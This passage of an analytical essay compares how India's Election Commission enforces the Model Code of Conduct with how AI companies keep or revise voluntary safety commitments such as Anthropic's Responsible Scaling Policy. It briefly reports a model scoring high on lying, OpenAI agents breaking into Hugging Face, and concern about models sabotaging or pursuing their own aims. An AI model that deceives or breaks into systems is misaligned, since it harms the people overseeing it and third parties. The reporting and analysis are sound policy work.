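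The harshest penalty, loss of recognition as a party, also has the clearest text. Indian Kanoon's *Section 16A in Election Symbols (Reservation and Allotment) Order, 1968* reproduces the rule. The Commission may act if a recognised party has failed or refused to observe the Model Code, has defied it, or has failed to follow the Commission's other lawful directions. It must first give the party a chance to explain itself, and may then withdraw recognition or suspend it on any terms it thinks appropriate.

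Recognition gives a party free broadcasting time and its own reserved symbol, such as the BJP's lotus, which many voters look for on the ballot instead of a name. Losing recognition doesn't abolish a party. In 1989 Parliament gave the Commission the power to register parties but not to strike them off for breaking the law, and the parliamentary committee described paragraph 16A as a power the Commission had assumed on its own.

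The Commission first used paragraph 16A in 2015, 21 years later. The National People's Party, a state party in Meghalaya, had to file its accounts for the 2014 general election by 26 August 2014 and ignored two reminders. In March 2015 the Commission asked why it should not act against the party, which promised to file by 15 April, then by 15 May, and missed both dates. The Commission suspended the party's recognition on 12 June 2015, according to Factly's *In a rare first, the Election Commission suspends the recognition*. An official told Deccan Herald that this was "a final notice before derecognition" and that the party could end the suspension by filing a proper statement.

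So the one clear use of paragraph 16A relied on the part about lawful directions and did not concern campaign conduct. The party also recovered completely. By June 2019 it governed Meghalaya, and the Commission had recognised it as a national party, according to Business Standard's *NPP gets national party status*.

Courts have tried to get the Commission to use its power under 16A more widely. The Bahujan Samaj Party (BSP) governed Uttar Pradesh, India's largest state, until 2012 and put up statues of elephants, its election symbol, in publicly funded parks. In 2016 the Delhi High Court told the Commission to write a rule against this and then consider whether the BSP had broken it. According to the directions, reprinted by SCC Online, the party was to have a chance to undo the damage, and the Commission was to start proceedings under 16A if it refused. The Commission wrote the rule, but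 the BSP kept its recognition, and an April 2024 notice in the Commission's *Updates From ECI* still described it as a national party. In a separate case about caste rallies, the Allahabad High Court confirmed that the Commission may use 16A for breaches of the Model Code, according to Verdictum.

The power is probably too large for most of the breaches it covers. Withdrawing the symbol of a party with tens of millions of supporters mid-election would punish voters and all its candidates for what one speaker said. The text also allows the Commission to set the terms of a suspension, so it could suspend a party in only one state, for only a week, or only from its free broadcasting time. No such limited suspension is on record, but unlike the order against Nath, it would at least rest on a written rule.

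### The 2019 election

On 15 April 2019, with voting under way, the Commission told the Supreme Court that it was "toothless" against hate speech. An Indian yoga teacher living in the United Arab Emirates had brought the case, seeking action against parties whose spokespeople made remarks based on caste and religion. The judges were unhappy with how little the Commission had done. ThePrint's *SC unhappy with poll body's action on hate speech violations* reports that they decided to examine the extent of its powers and summoned an official for the following day.

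Within hours the Commission banned four politicians from campaigning anywhere in India. Yogi Adityanath, the BJP chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, and Azam Khan, a Samajwadi Party candidate, were banned for 72 hours. Mayawati, the BSP leader, and Maneka Gandhi, a BJP national minister, were banned for 48. Khan had made a sexist remark about his opponent, and the others had made communal appeals. Officials said the Commission had never before imposed a nationwide ban, or any such ban on a chief minister, according to OrissaPOST's *EC gag order on Yogi, Maya, Maneka, Azam* (2019).

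The next day the Commission's lawyer told the judges, "We have found we have several powers." The Wire reported that Chief Justice Ranjan Gogoi said the Commission seemed to have "woken up". The Commission had used its existing powers under Article 324, and the threat of a public examination by the Supreme Court seems to have prompted it to act. Mayawati's lawyer complained that she had lost scheduled rallies without a hearing, but the judges told her to file a separate appeal.

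Congress complained about several of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speeches, including one in the town of Wardha on 1 April in which he reportedly told the crowd not to forgive Congress for insulting Hindus by coining the term "Hindu terror". It also objected to his use of the armed forces in the campaign. ISAS (2019), a brief from a research institute in Singapore, described a perception that the Commission had shown "some prevarication in timely decisions" on his speeches. The Supreme Court gave the Commission until 6 May to decide on the complaints.

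The Election Commission cleared six of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speeches and a television interview. Ashok Lavasa, one of the two commissioners who serve alongside the chief election commissioner, dissented on four of the speeches and on one by Amit Shah, then the BJP's president. The Hindu's *EC's clean chit to PM came amid dissent* (2019) also reports that Lavasa had wanted a police case and a 72-hour ban for Gulab Chand Kataria, a BJP politician in Rajasthan whom the majority only censured.

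Lavasa's disagreement did not appear in the orders. On 16 May he wrote to Sunil Arora, the Chief Election Commissioner, that taking part in the decisions was "futile" until the Commission recorded minority views, and he stayed away from meetings on the code. Arora replied that only quasi-judicial orders, in which an authority decides a case much as a court would, include dissents, and that rulings on the Model Code are not quasi-judicial. NDTV, which had seen the letters, reported that the Commission had passed no formal orders in the cases of Modi and Shah, so there was nothing in which to record a dissent. On 21 May the other two commissioners outvoted Lavasa on the issue. The Hindu reported that, under a written directive of 4 June, the parties would receive only the majority or unanimous decision.

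Arora had a respectable argument for not publishing dissents. Commissioners had traditionally kept their disagreements in internal files, and an article in Firstpost called Lavasa's complaint disingenuous for that reason. Publishing a split decision during a campaign also gives the losing side something to campaign on. But the claim that these decisions are not quasi-judicial is weak. The Commission sends the accused a notice, considers a reply, finds a breach and can bar them from campaigning for two or three days, which is close to what a court does. The 2013 parliamentary committee had described the Commission as a quasi-judicial body in election matters.

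The dissents leaked even though the Commission hid them. Voters learned from newspapers that one commissioner, Lavasa, thought the prime minister had broken the code, but they couldn't read his reasons or the majority's. S. Y. Quraishi, a former Chief Election Commissioner, argued in ThePrint's *Why SC judgement on CEC won't let him become caged parrot* that the episode had significantly lowered the Commission's reputation. Lavasa resigned in 2020, before he could become chief, to join the Asian Development Bank.

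### The 2024 election

On 21 April 2024 Modi told a rally at Banswara, Rajasthan, that Congress would take people's wealth and give it to "infiltrators", which listeners widely understood to mean Muslims. He added that women would lose their *mangalsutras*, the necklaces that married Hindu women wear. Congress, two communist parties and civil society groups complained.

The Commission sent its notice on 25 April to the BJP's president, J. P. Nadda. It sent a similar one to the president of Congress, Mallikarjun Kharge, about BJP complaints against him and Rahul Gandhi, Congress's best-known leader. Neither notice named the speakers, though the Commission attached the complaints. This was a change from earlier in the campaign, when the Commission had sent notices directly to less senior politicians, including Ghosh and Surjewala (The Pioneer, 2024).

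According to The Tribune, the Commission relied on Section 77 of the 1951 election act, which contains the travel exemption for star campaigners. The party chooses who gets the exemption, so it makes some sense to hold the party responsible for its star campaigners. The Commission said that parties had the main duty to rein them in and that individuals remained responsible for what they said. But if it had held both responsible, it would have sent two notices. It had issued the advisory behind the new approach on 1 March, and it was still writing to individual speakers in the weeks that followed.

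Both parties had until 29 April to reply. Nadda asked for two extensions and replied on 13 May; Kharge asked for one and replied on 6 May. On 22 May the Commission told both presidents that their defences were "not tenable". It directed the BJP and its star campaigners not to campaign along religious or communal lines. It told Congress not to give the false impression that anyone might abolish or sell the Constitution, and not to make potentially divisive statements about who serves in the armed forces. The Commission also noted that speakers on both sides had kept making such statements after the notices (Deccan Herald, 2024). Between 26 April and 15 May, Congress sent the Commission 12 more complaints and the BJP sent four.

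The Wire read the letter to Nadda as a ruling that the Banswara speech had broken the code. If so, the Commission found that the prime minister had broken the code but neither named nor penalised him. Banswara had voted on 26 April. The Wire also objected to the letter to Congress, because Gandhi's criticism of an army recruitment scheme looked more like criticism of government policy, which the code allows, than like using the army in a campaign.

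South First (2024) reported that Rao's son asked why his father had lost two days of campaigning while Modi faced no action. The Commission took similar time in both cases, 26 days from Rao's press conference to his ban and 31 days from Modi's Banswara speech to its directions. There is some justification for the different outcomes, since Rao's words were plain abuse and he had been warned twice before, while Modi's meaning depended on whom the audience took "infiltrators" to be. But the Commission had banned a chief minister for communal remarks in 2019, so it was able to judge such speech when it wanted to.

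| Speaker | Position at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yogi Adityanath, 2019 | BJP chief minister | 72-hour ban |
| Maneka Gandhi, 2019 | BJP minister in the national government | 48-hour ban |
| Mayawati, 2019 | Head of the BSP | 48-hour ban |
| Narendra Modi, 2019 | Prime minister | Cleared on six speeches, with a dissent on four |
| Amit Shah, 2019 | BJP president | Cleared, with a dissent |
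| Randeep Surjewala, 2024 | Congress member of Parliament | 48-hour ban |
| K. Chandrashekar Rao, 2024 | President of a regional party | 48-hour ban |
| Narendra Modi, 2024 | Prime minister | Directions to his party, which did not name him |
| Rahul Gandhi, 2024 | Leading Congress campaigner | Directions to his party, which did not name him |

These are the best-known cases, not a representative sample, but in them the Commission's treatment of politicians seems to depend more on rank than on party. It banned two senior BJP politicians, and in 2024 it protected the leaders of Congress from a finding that named them, as it did Modi. The treatment still wasn't equal, because the prime minister is also the head of the party in power and had far more attention to gain from a speech.

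### Cash during the Bihar election

In the 2025 election in Bihar, a poor state of about 130 million people, the Commission found government payments no easier to deal with than speeches, even though payments leave bank records and speeches have to be interpreted. The state's governing alliance, which included the BJP, launched a scheme that paid 10,000 rupees (a little over 110 dollars) to one woman in each family to start a small business. Modi sent the first payments, to 7.5 million women, on 26 September, according to PMIndia, the prime minister's website. The chief minister, Nitish Kumar, paid 2.5 million more women on 3 October and 2.1 million on 6 October (dates from The Federal, 2025). The Commission announced the election on 6 October, and the code began that day.

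The payments continued while the code was in force. Manoj Jha, an MP from Bihar's main opposition party, complained to the Commission in a letter on 31 October about further transfers on 17, 24 and 31 October. ThePrint's *RJD leader writes to EC, says Bihar govt violated MCC* (2025) adds that another was due on 7 November, between the voting days of 6 and 11 November. Shah told a rally on 31 October that 14.1 million women had received the money. Subtracting the 12.1 million paid before the code took effect leaves about two million payments, worth some 20 billion rupees. A later court petition put the number at 2.5 to 3.5 million.

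According to The Sunday Guardian's *RJD lodges complaint with EC against Bihar government's pre-poll fund disbursals*, unnamed officials replied for the government that the code restricts new schemes and that this one had been approved before the election was announced. This is a fair reading of Part VII, which forbids ministers to announce grants but does not require existing payments to stop. It also lets a government avoid the rule by launching a scheme ten days early.

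The Commission had been stricter in Telangana the year before. It delayed the last instalment of an existing payment to farmers until after the state had voted, because the Congress chief minister, Revanth Reddy, had told crowds that the money would arrive by 9 May. A second South First (2024) report quotes the order, in which the Commission called this a "clear violation" of the code. Prior approval therefore did not protect the Telangana scheme. The Commission could answer that Reddy had made the payment date a campaign promise. But Shah also talked about the Bihar payments at a rally, though he spoke of them in the past tense.

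A similar question arose in Maharashtra in January 2026, when the State Election Commission, a separate body that runs local elections, barred the BJP-led state government from paying women the January instalment of their monthly allowance in advance. The Hitavada's *Advance payment under 'Ladki Bahin' scheme barred during poll code* (2026) reports that a minister had said the money would arrive before a festival on 14 January, on the eve of the municipal elections. The commission's rule is easy to apply because it only requires comparing a payment with its normal date. It would not have caught the Bihar scheme, which was new and so had no normal date.

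The courts have not settled the Bihar case. The governing alliance won the election by a wide margin, and the Jan Suraaj Party, which had won no seats, asked the Supreme Court to order action over the payments as bribery. The judges refused to hear the petition and pointed the party to the High Court. Verdictum's *People Reject You, Then You Use Judicial Platforms To Get Popular* takes its title from the hearing. In February 2026 a petition before the Patna High Court (2026) asked for the dates and amounts of all the payments, the state's correspondence with the Commission, and an inquiry, preferably under a retired Supreme Court judge. No ruling can now affect how the women of Bihar voted in 2025.

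### Is the referee neutral?

The Commission's defence rests mostly on its record against governments, including the BJP's. In 2024 it removed senior officials who were also working for the chief minister in six states, four of which were governed by the BJP or its allies. It told the national government to stop sending WhatsApp messages that promoted its achievements. It had a post by the BJP's Karnataka branch taken down and had the police open a case over it. In 2019 two of its four nationwide bans were on BJP leaders.

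Critics answer that none of this affected the prime minister. Sushmita Dev, a Congress member of Parliament, told the Supreme Court in 2019 that inaction on complaints against the top BJP leaders was "a sign of invidious discrimination", as Madhyamam reported. In *Assembly Elections 2022*, Muley (2022), a practising advocate, thinks the Election Commission has done well on the whole but calls breaches rampant and often unpunished, though he gives no figures.

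Both sides can be right, because the Commission is often tough on government departments and officials and on second-rank leaders of every party, but cautious with top leaders. The critics' best evidence is Banswara, where the Commission rejected the party's defence but still named nobody. Their inference of party bias is the weakest part of their case, because it rests on a handful of cases and the Commission also rejected Congress's defence that day without naming any of its speakers.

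### When a breach pays

A simple condition from the economics of crime shows why the same code can restrain a local candidate and not a national leader. Let G be the gain from a breach, p the chance that somebody detects it, q the chance that the referee then acts, and C the cost of the penalty to the person or party. A breach pays when

G > p × q × C

The right-hand side is the penalty a calculating politician should expect on average. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates, and everything is measured in votes.

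| | G | p | q | C | p × q × C | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local candidate puts up illegal banners | 200 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 500 | 360 | No |
| National leader makes a divisive speech and risks a campaign ban | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 2,000,000 | 200,000 | Yes |
| The same speech, followed for certain by a letter to the party | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | Yes |

The referee can easily detect a breach by the national leader, because television carries the speech live. If the penalty is a ban, the referee would have to impose it more than half the time for the leader to expect to lose more than the speech gains (1,000,000 divided by 2,000,000). If the penalty is a letter, it would not deter the leader even if the referee sent one every time, because the leader would lose less from the letter than the speech gains.

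Timing changes C as well. A 48-hour ban in the first week of a campaign keeps a speaker from voters in every phase, while the same ban in the last week affects only the few states that have not yet voted. Waiting a month therefore makes the same penalty smaller. q can also change quickly. At the April 2019 hearing the Commission called itself toothless, and it banned a chief minister the same day.

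The condition leaves out several things. Some speeches lose votes, so G can be negative and the politician breaks the code by misjudgement. A ban can also rally supporters, who see it as persecution, and this reduces C or even turns it into a gain. Officials and candidates also obey some rules out of habit or because they think them fair, rather than by calculation. The condition still explains fairly well why a referee with only small penalties should focus on acting quickly and every time.

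### What a broken AI promise costs

An AI company that breaks a voluntary commitment faces the same calculation as a party, but there is no equivalent of the Election Commission to judge the breach. Detection is much less likely than for a campaign speech, since most breaches would happen inside the company. Apart from the few legal penalties that now apply, the consequences depend on whether staff, customers, the public and governments react, and they have done so unevenly.

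Staff have reacted most clearly. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". People familiar with the matter told Fortune that the team never received anything close to the promised share. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Losing senior researchers to a rival hurts a company in a field where few people can do the work, but it didn't make OpenAI keep the promise.

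Damage to reputation is easier to cause but harder to measure. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a safety document only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them and went on selling the model. The letter may have made another late report less likely, but there is no good way to tell.

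Customers rarely seem to leave over a safety commitment. The closest case came in early 2026, when the US Defense Department moved to cut off Anthropic, which had refused to lift its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI quickly signed its own deal with the department. Many people deleted ChatGPT in protest, Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart, and OpenAI tightened the contract's wording on surveillance. So customers can hurt a company within days, at least when the story is simple and switching to a rival is easy. But these users were not reacting to a broken promise, and a missing test result is a much less interesting story.

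Losing public contracts should be the strongest penalty for a breach, because a government can withhold a lot of money with one decision. It has not worked that way in practice. In August 2025 xAI released the coding model that scored far above the limit on lying in the safety framework it had published a week earlier. The following month the US government's purchasing agency agreed to offer xAI's models to every federal agency for 42 cents each. There is no sign that the safety framework came up in the negotiations. Anthropic did lose government business, but for keeping a restriction. To penalise broken promises, a government could write the seller's safety framework into the purchase terms and stop paying after a breach.

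## Keeping signatories from rewriting or abandoning their promises

A government would gain little by writing a company's safety framework into a contract if the company could change the framework just before breaking it. Indian parties cannot rewrite the Model Code because the Election Commission controls the text, but AI companies can change their own frameworks, and since 2025 some of the largest have loosened their promises to pause.

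### Who may change the Model Code

The Commission revises the code after consulting the recognised national and state parties. It sometimes gives way to their objections, but the final text binds all of them, including those that opposed it. It also binds independent candidates and the many small unrecognised parties, who are not consulted. A party can avoid the code only by not contesting elections.

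The manifesto rules are an example of a contested revision. In 2006 the DMK, a party in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, promised a free colour television to each household without one. It won and bought the sets with public money. Its rival, the AIADMK, won the next state election, in 2011, after promising electric fans, food mixers and laptops. S. Subramaniam Balaji, a resident of the state, argued in court that such promises amounted to bribing voters.

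The Supreme Court rejected that argument on 5 July 2013 in *S. Subramaniam Balaji v. State of Tamil Nadu*. The judges held that the law on corrupt practices covers what candidates and their agents do, while a manifesto sets out what a party would do in government. But they thought that free goods influence voters and damage the fairness of elections, so they told the Commission to write guidelines on manifestos, in consultation with the recognised parties, and add them to the Model Code. Parties often publish manifestos before the Commission announces an election, when the code is not yet in force, but the judges allowed an exception because manifestos are so closely tied to elections.

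The Commission met the parties that August. Some supported guidelines, but others said that making offers to voters was their right and their duty. Under the final text, from February 2014, parties may promise welfare because the Constitution says governments should provide it, but they should avoid promises that would unduly influence voters and should explain how they would pay for what they promise. The text does not list banned goods or limit cost, so a party could still defend a free television as welfare.

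In October 2022 the Commission told the parties that their explanations were too routine and vague to help voters. It proposed a standard form for each party to state what its promises would cost and how it would fund them. Congress and several other opposition parties objected that this was not the Commission's role, and the code still did not include the form at the 2024 general election.

An enforcer that can amend a code may still produce a weak amendment. The Model Code's limits on the party in power are strict partly because, at any given time, most parties are out of power and want them. But nearly every party makes expensive promises, so few had a reason to support a strict rule on manifestos.

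### Why parties stay

Parties complain about the Commission constantly, but no major party campaigns to abolish the code. One likely reason is that each expects to be in opposition some day and will then want its rivals restrained. Many parties already govern in some places and are in opposition in others, because India's states elect their own governments. In 2024 the code restrained the BJP as the national governing party but protected it in Telangana, where it was in opposition and the Commission delayed the Congress government's payment to farmers.

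The parties' behaviour fits this explanation. The BJP and Congress together filed about 265 complaints in the first two months of the 2024 campaign, so both evidently found the code useful against others. The explanation is still an inference, and it should hold less well if one party comes to expect to govern almost everywhere for a long time. That party could not leave the code, but it could stop caring whether anyone enforced it.

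### The promise Anthropic dropped

Each AI company writes its own safety framework and decides when to change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

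Anthropic used this procedure on 24 February 2026 to remove its best-known promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

That promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how it grew. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The 2024 version also allowed it if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to admit the overall danger and press the US government to act.

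Anthropic previously promised strong safeguards but could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. Under version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it promises less by default and will do more in certain circumstances.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a dangerous model | Pause, unless the exception for rivals applies | No general promise to pause |
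| Strong protection for future models, such as security against theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Covered by the general promise | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All rivals with such models have strong safety measures | Covered by the general promise | Delay until Anthropic matches them |

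"Highly capable" here means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The two promises to delay also depend on Anthropic's view of its rivals. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected these promises to do little good or harm because it is hard to know what competitors are doing.

Anthropic kept its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It also took on new duties to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals on which it will publicly grade itself. The goals are "not hard commitments". Later versions changed less, according to Anthropic. Version 3.1, from April, made clear that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a risk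 report and approve the reviewers.

One less noticed change shows why people worry about companies amending their own rules. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming hard to rule out confidently. If a model crossed that threshold, the company would have to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing aims of its own. Two weeks later Anthropic removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one, about compressing two years of progress. It had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the threshold, and its new risk reports cover much of the same ground, but it still removed the rule just as it was about to apply.

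### The case for the change and the case against it

Anthropic's main stated reason was a collective action problem. If one company paused while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky (2026), who had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, gave more reasons for the rewrite in his personal defence of it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and that the old policy would probably then require security against state-backed thieves. He saw no way to achieve this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic. This put enormous pressure on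 staff to conclude that a model was not dangerous. Karnofsky had felt the pressure himself, though he didn't think staff had made unreasonable calls.

This is a serious argument, because punishing a company for finding danger makes it less likely to look. Karnofsky also had evidence that the policy worked when its goals were achievable. He believes that without the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards), since that took work from many departments with other priorities.

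Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they valued the new reports. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the added transparency. They thought Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval for the most capable releases, without giving up much.

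Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, accepted the logic of Anthropic's change but objected to its claim that it "cannot" commit alone. He thought "will not" would have been more accurate. Chris Painter of METR, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, said Anthropic believed it had to move its safety plans into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models.

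The harshest complaint is that Anthropic benefited from a promise it did not intend to be binding. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, scolded a sceptic for failing to see that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. He correctly points out that the policy always allowed revisions, but people who raised that point before 2026 got a cold reception.

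### Did Washington force the change?

The timing looked suspicious because, as Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* pointed out, Anthropic published version 3 on the same day that news broke of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand for unrestricted military use of its models. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth planned to label it a supply chain risk and invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, according to CP24 (2026).

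There is little evidence that these threats caused the change. An Anthropic spokeswoman denied any link, and Karnofsky says he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year earlier. The Pentagon's demand also concerned the company's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, not the pause commitment. A company trying to appease the Pentagon would have given up those limits first, but Anthropic refused the demand two days after publishing version 3.

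Government inaction contributed to the rewrite. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Transformer that the company had hoped its promises would lead to a treaty or legislation, which had not happened. Karnofsky put less weight on this, calling the lack of regulation old news and the rewrite mainly a correction of design flaws. The two accounts are compatible, since a design that depends on governments joining in is flawed if they don't.

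### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI had made its own promise conditional in April 2025. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to keep developing it only if the risk was "high" or lower. The 2025 version still required safeguards but allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment and to remain more protective than the other developer.

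Google DeepMind included a similar condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that Google's own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. Anthropic reached a position close to this a year later. Google's condition attracted much less attention than Anthropic's, probably because Google had never made such a prominent promise to stop.

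Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, was firmer. In it, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached "critical" risk and not to release one at "high" risk until safeguards had reduced the danger, so any weakening of those promises must have come later.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause at danger thresholds, and accused them of "moving the goalposts".

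| Company | Result in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+, ranked first |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | Fourth, up from sixth |
| xAI | Failing grade, seventh, down from fourth |
| DeepSeek | Failing grade |
| Mistral | Failing grade |

The ranking measures much more than pause commitments. Months after dropping its commitment, Anthropic ranked first, and Meta rose two places in an edition that criticised it for weakening its commitment.

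The grades are open to reasonable objections. The institute has long argued for aggressive action on AI risk, and its panel included Stuart Russell, David Krueger and other researchers who share that concern. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers decide which safeguards to add. The reviewers relied mostly on public documents and a survey. Four companies, including all three with failing grades, did not answer the survey, so the failing grades may partly reflect the missing answers. A different panel might well have graded differently, but the finding on pause commitments depends much less on the panel's views, because anyone can compare the old and new texts of a framework.

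Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also signed the pause commitment at Seoul. Anthropic has not withdrawn, and in July 2026 its page on voluntary commitments still listed Seoul beside the Responsible Scaling Policy. A strict reader could find a conflict, since version 3 of that policy allows for the company going ahead at a high level of risk because its rivals are doing so. Anthropic could answer that the Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds, and nobody has the job of settling the question.

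### Why a lone pause is hard to keep

Suppose companies A and B are each training a model whose safeguards are not ready, and each can pause or continue. The illustrative scores below combine each company's profit with its share of the danger, and higher scores are better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 6, B 6 | A 1, B 8 |
| **A continues** | A 8, B 1 | A 3, B 3 |

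If B pauses, A scores 8 by continuing and 6 by pausing. If B continues, A scores 3 by continuing and 1 by pausing. Whatever B does, A scores higher by continuing, and the same is true of B. Both therefore continue and score 3, although each would score 6 if both paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies.

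If only A has promised to pause, B can continue and score 8, leaving A to choose between keeping its promise for a score of 1 and breaking it for a score of 3. Anthropic essentially argued in February 2026 that it did not want to be in A's position.

Now suppose each company promises to pause only as long as the other does, and a referee with access to both companies checks that they do. When the referee catches one continuing, it tells the other, which resumes work, and both score 3. If the referee catches half of all cheating, a company that cheats on an honest rival scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5 on average, and the rival scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

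| | B keeps the promise | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | A 6, B 6 | A 2, B 5.5 |
| **A cheats** | A 5.5, B 2 | A 3, B 3 |

A company that trusts its rival now does better by keeping the promise, which earns it 6 points, than by cheating, which earns it 5.5. This holds whenever the referee catches more than 40 per cent of cheating, even if it cannot fine anyone. A further 2-point penalty for getting caught would lower that threshold to about 29 per cent. But a company that expects its rival to cheat should still cheat, because it earns 3 points by cheating and 2 by keeping the promise. So the referee can sustain a joint pause but cannot start one between companies that distrust each other.

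The part of version 3 that ties Anthropic to its competitors' safety measures resembles this matched promise, except that Anthropic judges its rivals without a referee. METR, which now has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, might be able to do some of the checking if both companies agreed.

Karnofsky argues that the prisoner's dilemma doesn't describe the industry today. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as a chance to catch up. In the table, such a company might score a joint pause at 2 instead of 6. It would prefer that everyone continued, so it wouldn't sign, and a referee that can't impose penalties could not change its mind. This freedom to refuse is probably the most important difference from India, where a party that dislikes the code is still bound by it if it contests an election. There are also more than two AI developers, some of them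 in China, and each extra one makes a matched promise harder to arrange and check.

### Pauses without a promise

Since the summer of 2026, companies have paused training on their own, which complicates the picture. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, according to Nolan (2026).

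In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a longer delay (passage reproduced on LessWrong in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that the company also held back the general release of new models until its filters against misuse improved.

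These delays are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the table. How much a company loses by pausing alone depends on the length of the pause, and a company with a strong product can apparently withstand six weeks. The delays are weaker evidence that a company would hold back for a year. Anthropic chose the standard, length and timing, and it can resume when it is satisfied. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole infeasible and undesirable. He wants legislation to slow it, which suggests that he does not expect voluntary delays to be enough.

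### Changing a promise openly

The best defence of version 3 is that a company should publicly change a promise that no longer reduces risk, rather than breaking it privately later. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted the company to play down its own contribution to the danger. They preferred dropping the promise and explaining why. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke its word, but agrees that admitting this early was better than waiting until the day of a dangerous release. Habryka goes further and thinks the old policy was unworkable and should never have been published.

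They are right that openness is better than a quiet breach, but their defence leaves the company to decide when its own promise has stopped working. In 1997 the Punjab government also believed the rules were doing more harm than good, and it may have been right about some of the work it wanted to do. It could argue its case to the Commission and the courts, but it couldn't rewrite the code.

A company could accept a milder version of that limit and still be able to revise its commitments. It could publish any loosening 60 days before it took effect, apply the old rule to models already in training, and ask its outside assessors for a written opinion on the change. Anthropic could also require the consent of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it now only has to consult. These suggestions are inferences from the Indian arrangement, and the 60-day figure is arbitrary. Tighter rules should take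 effect at once, so somebody would have to decide which changes count as loosening. Version 3 would have been hard to classify because it both removed the pause and added the risk reports. The simplest answer is to judge each clause separately, so that a company cannot use a new report to excuse dropping an old limit.

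## Whether to put the code into law: the Indian argument since 1990

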